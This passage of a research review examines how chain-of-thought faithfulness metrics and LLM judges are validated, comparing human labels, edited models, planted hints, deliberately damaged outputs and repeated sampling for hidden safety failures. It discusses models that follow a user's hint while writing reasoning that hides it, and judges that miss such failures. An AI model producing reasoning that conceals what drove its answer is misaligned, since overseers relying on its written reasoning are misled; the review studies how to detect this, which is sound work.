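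The highest score in the main results, CC-SHAP's 0.939 with Gemma on the analogy task, may have little to do with faithfulness. An analogy such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France" works because both cities are capitals, or just because both are cities in those countries. Zaman and Srivastava changed the capitals in one copy of the model but left the cities in their countries. The explanation about cities is therefore true for both copies, so the faithful explanation always has the form "Paris is a city in France, as Athens is a city in Greece", and the unfaithful one always mentions capitals. A metric biased towards the wording about cities would score close to 1, and one with the opposite bias would score close to 0. CC-SHAP's 0.318 with Qwen on the same task is consistent with such a bias but doesn't prove it.

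In the other tasks, a tester could control for wording by reversing the roles. The metric would have to score the Berlin explanation higher for the Berlin copy and the London explanation higher for the London copy. If it always scored the same text higher, it would be right exactly half the time. This control serves the same purpose as a benign edit in a test of summary metrics.

The perplexity check shows whether an edit made an explanation more predictable, but not whether the model used the new fact when it answered. A model can repeat a fact from its prompt without relying on it. Edited models provide better grounds for a label than a reader's impression does, because the tester knows what changed. But the tester still has to infer that the model reasoned from the fact it was given.

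Other researchers have looked for known cases that don't require edited beliefs. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) used an outside criterion to predict which of two models would be more faithful, then tested new metrics on them. All the metrics distinguished the models, but one ranked them contrary to the prediction. That counts against the metric only if the prediction was right, and two models provide little other evidence for checking the prediction.

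Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, designed tasks in which a model's output reveals some of the intermediate steps it must have taken. As a hypothetical example, a model that can reliably give the third letter of any country's capital must first identify the capital. They used 13 such tasks and 10 models to label 3,066 chains of thought automatically. Most existing metrics performed close to chance on them, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.70 for whole chains. The labels don't depend on a reader's impression or a successful edit, but they are available only for tasks that reveal the necessary steps, and most questions people ask a model can be answered in more than one way.

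## Do human labels and planted failures favour the same explanation metrics?

Researchers have tested three explanation metrics on both human labels and edited models, and the two tests rank them in opposite orders. Shen and colleagues used F1 to measure how well each metric identified the chains of thought that their experts had labelled unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava gave a model altered facts and measured how often each metric scored the matching explanation higher. The table shows each study's results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the study's four subjects or tasks.

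| Metric | F1 against human labels | Diagnosticity on edited models |
|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes | 47% | 0.52 |
| Early answering | 40% | 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 33% | 0.56 |
| Guessing | 40% | 0.50 |

The reversal is only weak evidence of a conflict, because the scores on edited models are close together and the two studies used different questions. Angdembay and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing one metric against the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench and then against hints they had planted.

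### Rebuilding an answer from a damaged chain

The metric is a step-removal score. The tester deletes each step of a chain in turn and measures how far the probability of the model's answer moves:

score = (1/T) × sum over all steps i of |P(answer given the whole chain) − P(answer given the chain without step i)|

T is the number of steps. A high score means that the answer depends on the written steps, so the metric's designers treat it as a sign of faithfulness.

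Suppose a model has to work out how many masks a ward has left after using 30 from 4 boxes of 25. It writes "4 × 25 = 100", then "100 − 30 = 70", then "So 70 masks are left", and gives 70 a probability of 0.96. When each step is deleted in turn, the probability of 70 becomes 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96. The score is the average drop, (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.00) / 3, or about 0.02. It is low because the model can easily redo any missing step.

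Now suppose the model can't solve a harder problem, but a user has suggested answer B, and the model writes three steps that lead to B. The tester scores the chain without the user's suggestion, so only the written steps support B. The probability of B is 0.90 with the whole chain, and 0.50, 0.30 or 0.70 when the first, second or third step is deleted. The score is the average drop, (0.40 + 0.60 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.40, which is twenty times the score of the honest sum.

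The real scores show the same pattern as these invented numbers. On 633 labelled chains from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.349 (95% confidence interval 0.305 to 0.389), so it tended to give unfaithful chains higher faithfulness scores than faithful ones.

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| Wrong answer | 0.371 | 0.397 |

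Chains that experts considered faithful and that reached the right answer scored far lower than the rest. Angdembay and colleagues think this is because a model that has really solved a problem can recover from a deletion, unlike one that has written a justification for a fixed answer. If so, the metric measures how much an answer depends on the text, and this dependence is often strongest when the text is a rationalisation. The average scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

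### Why wrong answers matter so much

On the same chains, whether an answer was wrong predicted an "unfaithful" label better than the step-removal score did, with an AUROC of 0.696 compared with 0.651. The score reached 0.651 only when its direction was reversed, though the gap between the two is small enough to be chance.

Across all 1,303 labelled chains, 69% of those labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer, compared with 29% of those labelled faithful, which is why a wrong answer predicts the unfaithful label so well. Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful therefore has a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.71. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUROC is the average of the two, or 0.70.

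Only an LLM judge beat this, with an AUROC of 0.782. Angdembay and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question and the model's response, but not the correct answer, and asked it to score unfaithfulness from 0 to 100. They told it that it was not judging correctness, but its scores also predicted which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.684.

A metric can therefore score well on this benchmark just by detecting wrong answers. The researchers tested each method separately on right and wrong answers to remove that advantage.

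| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal, reversed | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Change in answer probabilities from step to step, reversed | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Number of steps that don't follow from earlier ones | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.830 | 0.679 |

On right answers, three metrics carry some information, but two only when reversed. A developer who used step removal as intended would get 0.333. The third metric mostly measures length, because longer chains contain more steps of every kind. The *share* of unsupported steps was no better than guessing.

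On wrong answers, none of the metrics did detectably better than chance. Step removal might still carry a weak signal, since its confidence interval extends to 0.598. The judge also did worse on wrong answers, but the gap varied by subject. Its AUROC fell from 0.905 on right answers to 0.880 on wrong ones for algebra problems, and from 0.724 to 0.604 for questions about common misconceptions. The judge may do better on algebra because each line of working is easier to check.

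Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the link between wrong answers and unfaithful chains may partly reflect how people labelled the benchmark, since the annotators could probably see which answers were right. They reply that the split looks the same when they use the benchmark's plain faithful-or-unfaithful label instead of its four-way code. This isn't a strong reply, because the plain label comes from the same annotation process.

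The link could also be real. A model that doesn't know an answer may guess and then invent a justification, so unfaithful reasoning may be more common when models are wrong. We can't tell from the labels alone whether the link is real or annotators marked down wrong answers.

The strength of the link also depends on the version of the labels. The 69% comes from a release dated May 2026. The counts in the benchmark's original paper give 52%, and would give wrongness an AUROC of only about 0.64. Between the two versions, the number of right answers labelled unfaithful fell from 185 to 107 even though the total number of chains grew, so the labels evidently weren't settled despite the experts' high final agreement.

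### The same score on planted hints

To test the metric without annotators, Angdembay and colleagues took problems that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong and asked them again, adding a user's tentative suggestion of the right answer. They kept the chains in which the model switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion, and compared them with chains from problems the same model had solved unaided. All the chains ended in right answers, so the metric couldn't separate the two groups by whether their answers were correct.

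Step removal again scored below chance, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. The 
figures were nearly the same, at 0.390 and 0.270, when the researchers replaced the user's suggestion with an impersonal note quoting an answer key.

Angdembay and colleagues warn that this result comes partly from how the test set was built, which makes it weaker as independent confirmation than it looks. The chains that count as faithful all come from problems the model could solve by itself, and those are the problems where it should be able to rebuild its answer after a deletion. The test is better evidence for their account of what the score measures than for the claim that the score is inversely related to faithfulness.

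The planted label is also uncertain, because the models answered with some randomness and could have corrected a wrong answer without the hint. When the researchers gave Llama the same problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them, so many of the chains labelled as relying on the hint may be ordinary, successful reasoning. Only 47 of Llama's 185 problems stayed wrong on two further attempts, and a step-removal score for those alone would be more convincing.

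Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tasks, which need neither hints nor annotators, provide better support. Angdembay and colleagues report that metrics that alter the chain also scored below chance on these tasks.

### Do planted cases resemble the labelled ones?

Angdembay and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. If a classifier trained on planted cases can also identify the chains that people labelled unfaithful, the two groups probably have something in common.

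They planted unfaithful chains in two ways. The first used the hints. In the second, they gave a model the right answer and told it to write a convincing derivation, then compared the result with chains in which the same model had solved the problem itself. These rationalisations were easy to make, and classifiers distinguished them from genuine solutions better than chance in all seven models tested.

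But the classifiers trained on them didn't transfer to the human-labelled chains. The AUROC averaged over Llama's layers was 0.431 on wrong answers and 0.557 on right ones, and neither result was significantly better than guessing. Qwen's classifiers didn't transfer to right answers either.

Classifiers trained on hinted chains did transfer in some settings. After training on mathematics problems, Llama's reached 0.616 on the labelled chains with wrong answers, which was statistically significant, while Qwen's reached only 0.484. After training on hinted logic questions, Qwen's classifiers transferred weakly and Llama's didn't. The researchers call the logic results exploratory.

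Problem difficulty probably doesn't explain this result. The hinted chains came from problems the model had first got wrong, so the classifier could have learned to recognise hard problems. To check this, the researchers trained another classifier on the questions alone. It could partly separate hinted from unaided chains (0.646), but it didn't transfer to the labelled ones (0.413).

The result is still puzzling because the hinted chains, which all end in right answers, resemble labelled chains that end in wrong ones. Perhaps the written reasoning in both groups isn't what the model would have relied on by itself, but nobody has shown this for the labelled chains.

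An AUROC of 0.616 in one model is modest evidence that human labels and planted hints capture some of the same thing. The instructed rationalisations were the cleanest planted cases but matched the labelled cases poorly, which is a warning to developers who build test sets this way. The warning assumes that the labels are right, though, and the mismatch could instead come from errors in the labels.

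### A planted hint still needs a reader

A tester who plants a hint knows what may have influenced the answer, but a person or program must still decide whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much measured faithfulness depends on that decision.

Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with five types of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young ran the models at the least random setting, so chance switches should be rarer than in Angdembay and colleagues' test. Young used three methods to decide whether each chain acknowledged the hint.

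| Method | Chains counted as faithful |
|---|---|
| 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same patterns, then a vote by three language models on the remaining chains | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The gaps are much larger for some hints than for others. When the hint was someone's suggested answer, the patterns-and-vote method counted 97.3% of chains as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the patterns-and-vote method counted the chain as faithful, and in 2 cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. The two agreed on 56.5% of these chains, with a kappa of 0.06, which is barely better than chance. For hints about how the answer would be graded, the rates were much closer, at 80.6% and 77.7%.

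The disagreement is mostly about what counts as acknowledging a hint. In a typical case, a chain mentions that a professor suggested B, followed by a statement that careful analysis also leads to B. The text patterns match the mention of the professor and classify the chain as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4 classifies it as unfaithful, because the chain doesn't present the suggestion as a reason for the answer.

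Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems better here. The model had changed its answer to match the professor's, so its claim to have reached B by analysis is doubtful, and mentioning the professor doesn't make that claim true. Claude Sonnet 4 wasn't always stricter than the patterns-and-vote method, however. When the hint was in the question's metadata, it accepted more chains (69.9% against 60.4%), sometimes because of vague phrases such as "expected format".

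The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the patterns-and-vote method and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels, so the study can't establish which method is most accurate.

Judges can also be poor at detecting plain mentions. In their later paper on hints, Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether chains mentioned a hint. It agreed with their annotations 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its sensitivity 31%. Because mentions were rare, the model could miss most of them and still agree often. They therefore repeated their main tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

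Those conclusions challenge the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that a model had written after seeing a hint and attached them to the same questions without the hint. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the chain must carry some of the hint's influence. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the chains had a significant effect of this kind in all three small models and all three tasks of the main experiment, even though they never mentioned the professor.

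Zaman and Srivastava offer further evidence that such chains may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They sampled many chains for each question, and with the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains from Gemma-3-4B mentioned it was close to 0.9. This support is weaker than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its chains would also reach 0.89 in 16 attempts, and a user normally sees only one chain. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should accumulate similarly for every kind of hint, whereas sampling more chains hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answer.

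### Which evidence should correct the other?

One response to the conflict is to check artificial tests against human labels, since people labelled chains that models wrote in ordinary conditions. Angdembay and colleagues recommend comparing planted test sets with annotated data before relying on the planted sets.

Some researchers already use the labels to check methods that examine a model's internals. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a detector that traces part of a model's computation for each sentence and compares it with the written reasoning. They tested it on FaithCoT-Bench, whose annotators saw only the text. If the detector found a real mismatch behind reasoning that looked fine to the annotators, the test would count it as a false alarm.

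The opposite response is to check readers' judgments against planted causes, because readers can't see the computation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, go further and argue that even similar activity inside a model isn't enough without a causal test. In five small models, they identified internal features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. They then removed these shared features and measured how far the answer's probability fell. A case with above-average overlap was only 8% more likely than usual to show an above-average fall. Interventions like this don't depend on annotators who can't see the computation, but planted hints have other problems, including models that switch answers by chance and disputes over what counts as mentioning the hint.

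A third possibility is that the tests measure two different properties under one name. Dependence is whether the model's answer relies on the written chain, and disclosure is whether the chain reveals what influenced the answer. The two invented chains from earlier differ on both.

| | Does the answer depend on the chain? | Does the chain disclose what influenced the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum about the masks | hardly | yes |
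| Derivation of the user's suggestion | strongly | no |

This explains the step-removal results better than either of the other responses. The score measures whether the answer depends on the chain's steps, while the hint test measures whether the chain discloses the hint, so a chain can score high on one and fail the other even when both measurements are correct. This also explains how Zaman and Srivastava's chains could carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

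It doesn't explain why the human labels are so closely tied to wrong answers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured whether models relied on earlier steps that their reasoning didn't logically need. The measure responded as intended to planted hidden dependence, but it was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether answers were right. The annotators may therefore have been judging a different construct, or the right construct with a bias against wrong answers.

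Researchers could distinguish between those two explanations by giving annotators an answer key that is wrong for a random half of the questions. If the labels follow the false key, the annotators are partly judging correctness. If the labels stay the same, the link with wrong answers is more likely to be real, at least on questions too hard for the annotators to solve themselves.

A second experiment would mix hinted chains with ordinary ones and have annotators label them all without knowing which were which. The hint's effect would need to be beyond doubt, as it would be if the model chose the hinted answer in 18 of 20 attempts with the hint and 1 of 20 without it. If annotators marked most of the hinted chains as unfaithful, there would be some reason to trust their labels over artificial tests. If they accepted the clean derivations, as the example from Angdembay and colleagues suggests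 they would, human labels couldn't be the standard for undisclosed influences.

Testing whether dependence and disclosure are distinct constructs would take something like Campbell and Fiske's table. Researchers would measure both on the same chains, once by reading the text and once by intervening on the model. If the constructs are distinct, the two measures of dependence should agree with each other more than either agrees with the measures of disclosure. If the two reading-based scores agree mainly with each other, the readers are probably responding to how the chain looks.

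## Can an automated judge agree with people and still miss failures?

In many of these tests, a language model now does the reading that people used to do. Developers usually justify using an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites the best-known early result, a 2023 study in which strong judges matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. *MindTailor* (2026) gives the study's figures as about 81% excluding ties and 63% including them.

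Agreement between automated judges and people varies widely in recent studies. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges graded models' attempts to discover scientific laws on three scales. Their kappa with the combined labels of five experts was 0.77 to 0.84, about the same as between pairs of experts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges' scores for legal reasoning correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average scores of three human annotators.

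The legal judges agreed with each other far more than the annotators did. On comprehensiveness, the judges' agreement was 0.41 and the annotators' was 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that the judges followed a consistent pattern of their own that did not match human judgement. That may be right, but annotators who agree this little are also a poor standard to compare judges against. If each annotator's scores have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three annotators' scores has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.48.

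Some comparisons also make the judge look better than it is. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that a judge of argument quality agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. But it is easier to agree with a majority than with an individual. If people split 67 to 33 on every pair of arguments, two of them will agree 56% of the time, but a typical person will agree with the majority 67% of the time. The judge's lead over a typical person would then be 5 percentage points instead of 16.

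*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often give an answer even when they have no real opinion, so an automated judge that reproduces such answers isn't measuring real opinions.

Even when the labels are good, a judge can agree with nearly all of them and still miss the rare failures.

### Errors that judges should have caught

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested whether automated judges notice planted errors. They had GPT-4-turbo answer 500 prompts and then alter its own answers in 22 ways, such as misspelling words, swapping names, ignoring instructions and using the wrong units. People checked the edits. Of the 2,400 edited answers, 1,884 contained a real error, and 516 had changes that shouldn't affect the score. The five models tested as judges missed more than half of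 the errors on average. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers used the judge. The table combines the results for all 22 kinds of error, weighted by the number of each kind in the test. The last column is the share of errors caught minus the share of harmless edits penalised.

| Judge and method | Errors missed | Harmless edits penalised | Difference |
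|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, score with explanation | 48% | 29% | 23 points |
| GPT-4-turbo, score with rubric | 67% | 4% | 29 points |
| GPT-4-turbo, choice between two answers, with rules | 49% | 28% | 23 points |
| GPT-4-turbo, score against a correct answer | 21% | 37% | 42 points |
| Llama-3-70B, score against a correct answer | 3% | 87% | 10 points |

A rubric raises the share of errors GPT-4-turbo misses from 48% to 67%, but it also nearly stops the model from reacting to harmless edits, and the difference between its reactions to real errors and harmless edits grows slightly. One reason may be that the rubric had only three score levels, so many changes were too small to move the score. Llama-3-70B's near-perfect detection rate is misleadingly high, because any score below perfect counted as a detection and the model almost never gave a perfect score.

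Judges sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score. Counting those cases as detections improved the results only slightly.

Newer judges still miss many planted failures, but the tests have also become harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted failures in the work of research agents, which are AI systems that search for information and write reports. Two annotators checked each failure and agreed with a kappa of 0.86. The judge scored the original and damaged versions separately and succeeded only if it scored the original higher.

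| Judge | Reasoning | Use of tools | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |

A tie counts as a failure here, as it did in Zaman and Srivastava's test of explanation metrics, so scores below 50% don't mean that these judges did worse than guessing. Qwen3-32B, a small open model, scored 0% on reasoning, almost certainly because it gave both versions of nearly every pair the same score. Some of the low scores may therefore come from coarse scales rather than from a preference for the damaged version. Ties are still a problem for a developer who wants the judge to pick the better of two reports. Judges did better when they assessed one step or passage at a time instead of the whole.

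*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement and detection with the same judges on grade-school mathematics answers. The labels recorded whether an answer was correct, not whether people liked it. A language model then worsened answers the judge had accepted, and another model checked the edits. Each range covers two models that wrote the edits.

| Judge | Matches the label | Notices a worsened answer |
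|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 49–68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 41–55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 9–10% |

A judge can therefore match nearly all the labels on ordinary answers and still accept about half of the deliberately worsened ones. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict after fewer than 1% of harmless edits, so it wasn't rejecting edited answers at random. Some of the worsened answers may have been only slightly worse, since its detection rate was 14 percentage points higher when Kimi K3 wrote the edits than when Qwen 3.8 Max did.

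Agreement still helped identify the better judge. The three judges ranked in the same order on both measures, and again on chatbot conversations. Repeatability was a worse guide. When Gemma 3 4B compared pairs of answers based on web searches, it changed its verdict less than 1% of the time when it repeated the same comparison, but 14% to 16% of the time after a harmless edit.

### Noticing an error and finding it

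A judge can also flag a faulty output for the wrong reason. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested for this with 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. They replaced one step in the middle of each solution with a plausible but illogical version, then asked three judges from 2025 to find it. They call this a test of faithfulness, by which they mean that each step follows from the earlier ones and no essential step is missing. The test can't show whether the text reflects a model's internal process.

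| Judge | Flags the altered step | Flags the original step | Flags the altered solution | Names the right step | Flags the original solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

In the first two columns, the judge received one step and everything before it, and had to determine whether the step followed. In the other columns, it received the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step, if there was one.

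The judges flagged about nine in ten of the altered solutions, but also about half of the flawless ones, so some of their correct verdicts must have been luck. They named the right step in 56% to 68% of cases, which is a better estimate of how many planted errors they found. When they named the wrong step, they tended to pick an earlier one, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

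A judge has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer solution. If o4-mini had an independent 10.4% chance of wrongly flagging each step, it would raise at least one false alarm in 76% of 13-step solutions. Its actual rate of 40.4% on whole solutions is therefore not surprising. A few of these alarms may have been right, since the annotators could have overlooked errors.

The judges missed different errors, and Mittal and Arike suggest that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%. But a developer who accepted a flag from any of the three would also get the false alarms from all three.

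Missing steps were harder to notice than wrong ones. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the middle steps and had the judges rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the judges' average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3, while GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see the original solution and the deleted steps. GPT-4.1's rating is also a model's opinion, but the result matches Fox and colleagues' finding that judges of medical notes were much worse at noticing omissions than false additions.

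### Asking for both kinds of evidence

Two recent projects report agreement and failure detection side by side. AutoMetrics, the system built by Ryan and colleagues, creates a metric from fewer than 100 human ratings. A language model proposes grading criteria, the system adds existing metrics that look relevant, and a regression gives the most weight to those that best predict the ratings. The researchers then measure three things:

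- Criterion validity is the Kendall correlation between the metric's scores and human ratings.
- Sensitivity is the share of deliberately worsened outputs that score below their originals.
- Stability is 1 minus the average change in score, up or down, after a harmless edit.

On three of the tasks (simplifying sentences, answering as a chatbot and planning travel), the metrics' Kendall correlations with human ratings were 0.32, 0.34 and 0.37 with Qwen3-32B as the underlying model. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.34 means that the metric and the human ratings put two outputs in the same order 67% of the time. Sensitivity to deliberate damage on these tasks was between 81.0% and 97.8%. The metrics were therefore much better at detecting damage than at reproducing people's preferences, the reverse of the pattern in *MAWILE*. The damage was probably larger than the usual differences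 between outputs, and some of the disagreement with people must come from noise in the ratings.

High sensitivity and high stability don't guarantee a good metric. Suppose an output scores 0.80, a damaged version 0.79 and a harmlessly reworded version 0.78. If every output behaved this way, sensitivity would be 100% and stability 0.98, even though rewording lowers the score more than damage does. Sensitivity doesn't measure the size of the drop, and stability doesn't compare the change from rewording with the change from damage. In their work on summaries, Ramprasad and Wallace avoided this problem by comparing the two changes directly.

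*Litmus* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of coverage, the share of a fixed list of possible failures that at least one metric addresses. The paper's tool reads an AI system's source code, asks the system's developers what should count as success or failure, and designs 12 to 14 metrics for different stages of the system. The paper measures validity as the correlation between the metrics' scores and labels of output quality. It also borrows AutoMetrics' measure of sensitivity to damage.

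The table gives their results for a system that answers scientific questions, the only one of the three systems tested that had labels from an outside source. The first two columns show correlations with those labels, one for each of two judge models. In DynamicRubric, a language model writes its own grading rubric.

| Method | Validity, Claude as judge | Validity, GPT-5.5 as judge | Coverage | Sensitivity to damage |
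|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litmus | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| AutoMetrics | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| DynamicRubric, fine-tuned | 0.27 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| DynamicRubric, new rubric for each answer | −0.06 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| DynamicRubric, one rubric for all answers | −0.12 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

With Claude as the judge, all five methods detected nearly all the damage, but their correlations with the labels ranged from −0.12 to 0.72. A developer who tested only with damaged answers would have considered them equally good. The low correlations rose sharply with GPT-5.5 as the judge, so they weren't due to the rubrics alone. The sample was small, with 58 questions for validity and 10 damaged outputs at five levels of severity for sensitivity.

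Coverage is weaker evidence because a metric designed to catch unsupported claims counts as covering that failure even if it doesn't work. On a system that assesses audit risks, using one rubric for all answers covered none of the listed failures, yet its correlation with the labels was 0.28, close to Litmus's 0.32. Coverage also grows with the number of metrics. When the researchers limited Litmus to eight metrics, the same number as AutoMetrics, it kept its lead on only one of the three systems. They also wrote the lists of failures themselves and used a language model to classify which ones each metric addressed. Even so, a low coverage score is useful because it shows a developer which failures no metric was designed to catch.

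### When one flag in 150 counts as a failure

Some failures stay hidden because testers run each prompt too few times. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt 1% of the time, five responses have a 5% chance of including an unsafe answer, while 150 responses have a 78% chance. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) looks for such prompts. It counts a hidden failure when a judge flags none of the first 5 responses to a prompt but at least one of 150 further responses.

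They tested two small models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Responses flagged, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no flag in 5 responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among those prompts | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The overall failure rate hardly changed, so five responses per prompt were enough to estimate it, but not to identify the prompts that could cause a failure. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from a prompt's content whether it would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked as riskiest contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, while a random 10% would contain about 10%.

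All of these counts depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. One of the authors labelled 200 responses without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 80.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.598. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Author: failure | Author: no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: failure | 73 | 17 |
| Judge: no failure | 23 | 87 |

The judge caught 73 of the 96 failures (76.0%), and 73 of its 90 flags were right (81.1%). It is tempting to conclude that about 81% of the reported hidden failures are real. But the 81% applies to single responses, and one false flag among 150 is enough to turn a safe prompt into a hidden failure. If the judge wrongly flags each safe response with probability f, the chance that it flags a completely safe prompt at least once is

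1 − (1 − f)¹⁵⁰.

This is 14% when f is 0.1%, and 78% when f is 1%. A false-alarm rate of 0.12%, or about one response in 860, could produce all 790 of Qwen's hidden failures, and a rate of about one in 3,900 could produce all 214 of Gemma's. A sample of 200 responses can't rule out rates this low. Even if all 200 had been safe and the judge had flagged none, the false-alarm rate could have been as high as 1.5%.

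That is a worst case rather than an estimate, and some evidence counts against it. Random false alarms would be spread evenly over the prompts, but the classifier could partly predict where the flags would appear. Also, of the 771 prompts where the judge flagged a failure in Qwen's first five responses, it flagged 764 again in the separate run of 150. Consistent flags could still be wrong, because a judge may misread answers about certain topics every time. The surest check would be for a person to read the flagged responses for the 214 Gemma prompts.

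The failures the search missed are harder to count. If the judge misses 24% of failures at random, a prompt that produces one failure in 150 responses has a 24% chance of escaping notice. The chance falls to 6% with two failures and 1.4% with three, so repeated sampling would make up for most of the judge's mistakes. But if the judge always misread a certain kind of unsafe answer, it could miss every failure on a prompt, however many responses were sampled.

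The 24% may be far too low. The judge flagged 45% of the labelled sample but only 7.54% and 0.63% of the full runs, so the sample can't have been a simple random draw. The sample's error rates also don't apply to the full runs. The judge wrongly flagged 17 of the sample's 104 sound responses (16%), and at that rate false alarms alone would have exceeded the total number of flags in the full runs.

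The sample's mix of verdicts didn't match that of Qwen's full run, but the responses within each verdict may still have been typical. The author found failures in 23 of the 110 responses that the judge had passed, or 21%. If the same share of all the passed responses in the full run were failures, Qwen's true failure rate would be about 25%, and the judge would have caught only about a quarter of the failures. This estimate could be badly wrong, because the 110 responses may not be representative. Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen responses that the judge had passed would give a much better one.

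### Searching models for unwanted behaviour

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool from Anthropic, measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. A researcher first describes the behaviour. Language models then work out what it would look like, invent scenarios that might provoke it, and play the user in conversations with the model under test. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or higher.

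The developers checked the judge against their own labels for 40 conversations covering 12 behaviours. Of the 11 judge models they tried, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.86 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The correlation may also be slightly inflated because the developers picked the best of 11 judges and had refined the judge's instructions after studying these models' mistakes. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on conversations with very low or very high scores, which matter most when the result depends on a cutoff.

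The researchers also tested Bloom on models with known behaviours. They used instructions, rather than training, to make Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 show one of ten quirks, such as promoting itself or forming emotional bonds with users. The judge didn't see the instructions. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instructions, and the scores clearly separated the two for nine of the ten quirks.

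The exception was self-promotion. When the developers read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. Anyone who had assumed that the ordinary model did not promote itself would have wrongly counted this result as Bloom's mistake. The developers had good reason to read these conversations closely, but the nine successes need the same scrutiny, because an instructed model might, for example, score higher simply by behaving oddly in general.

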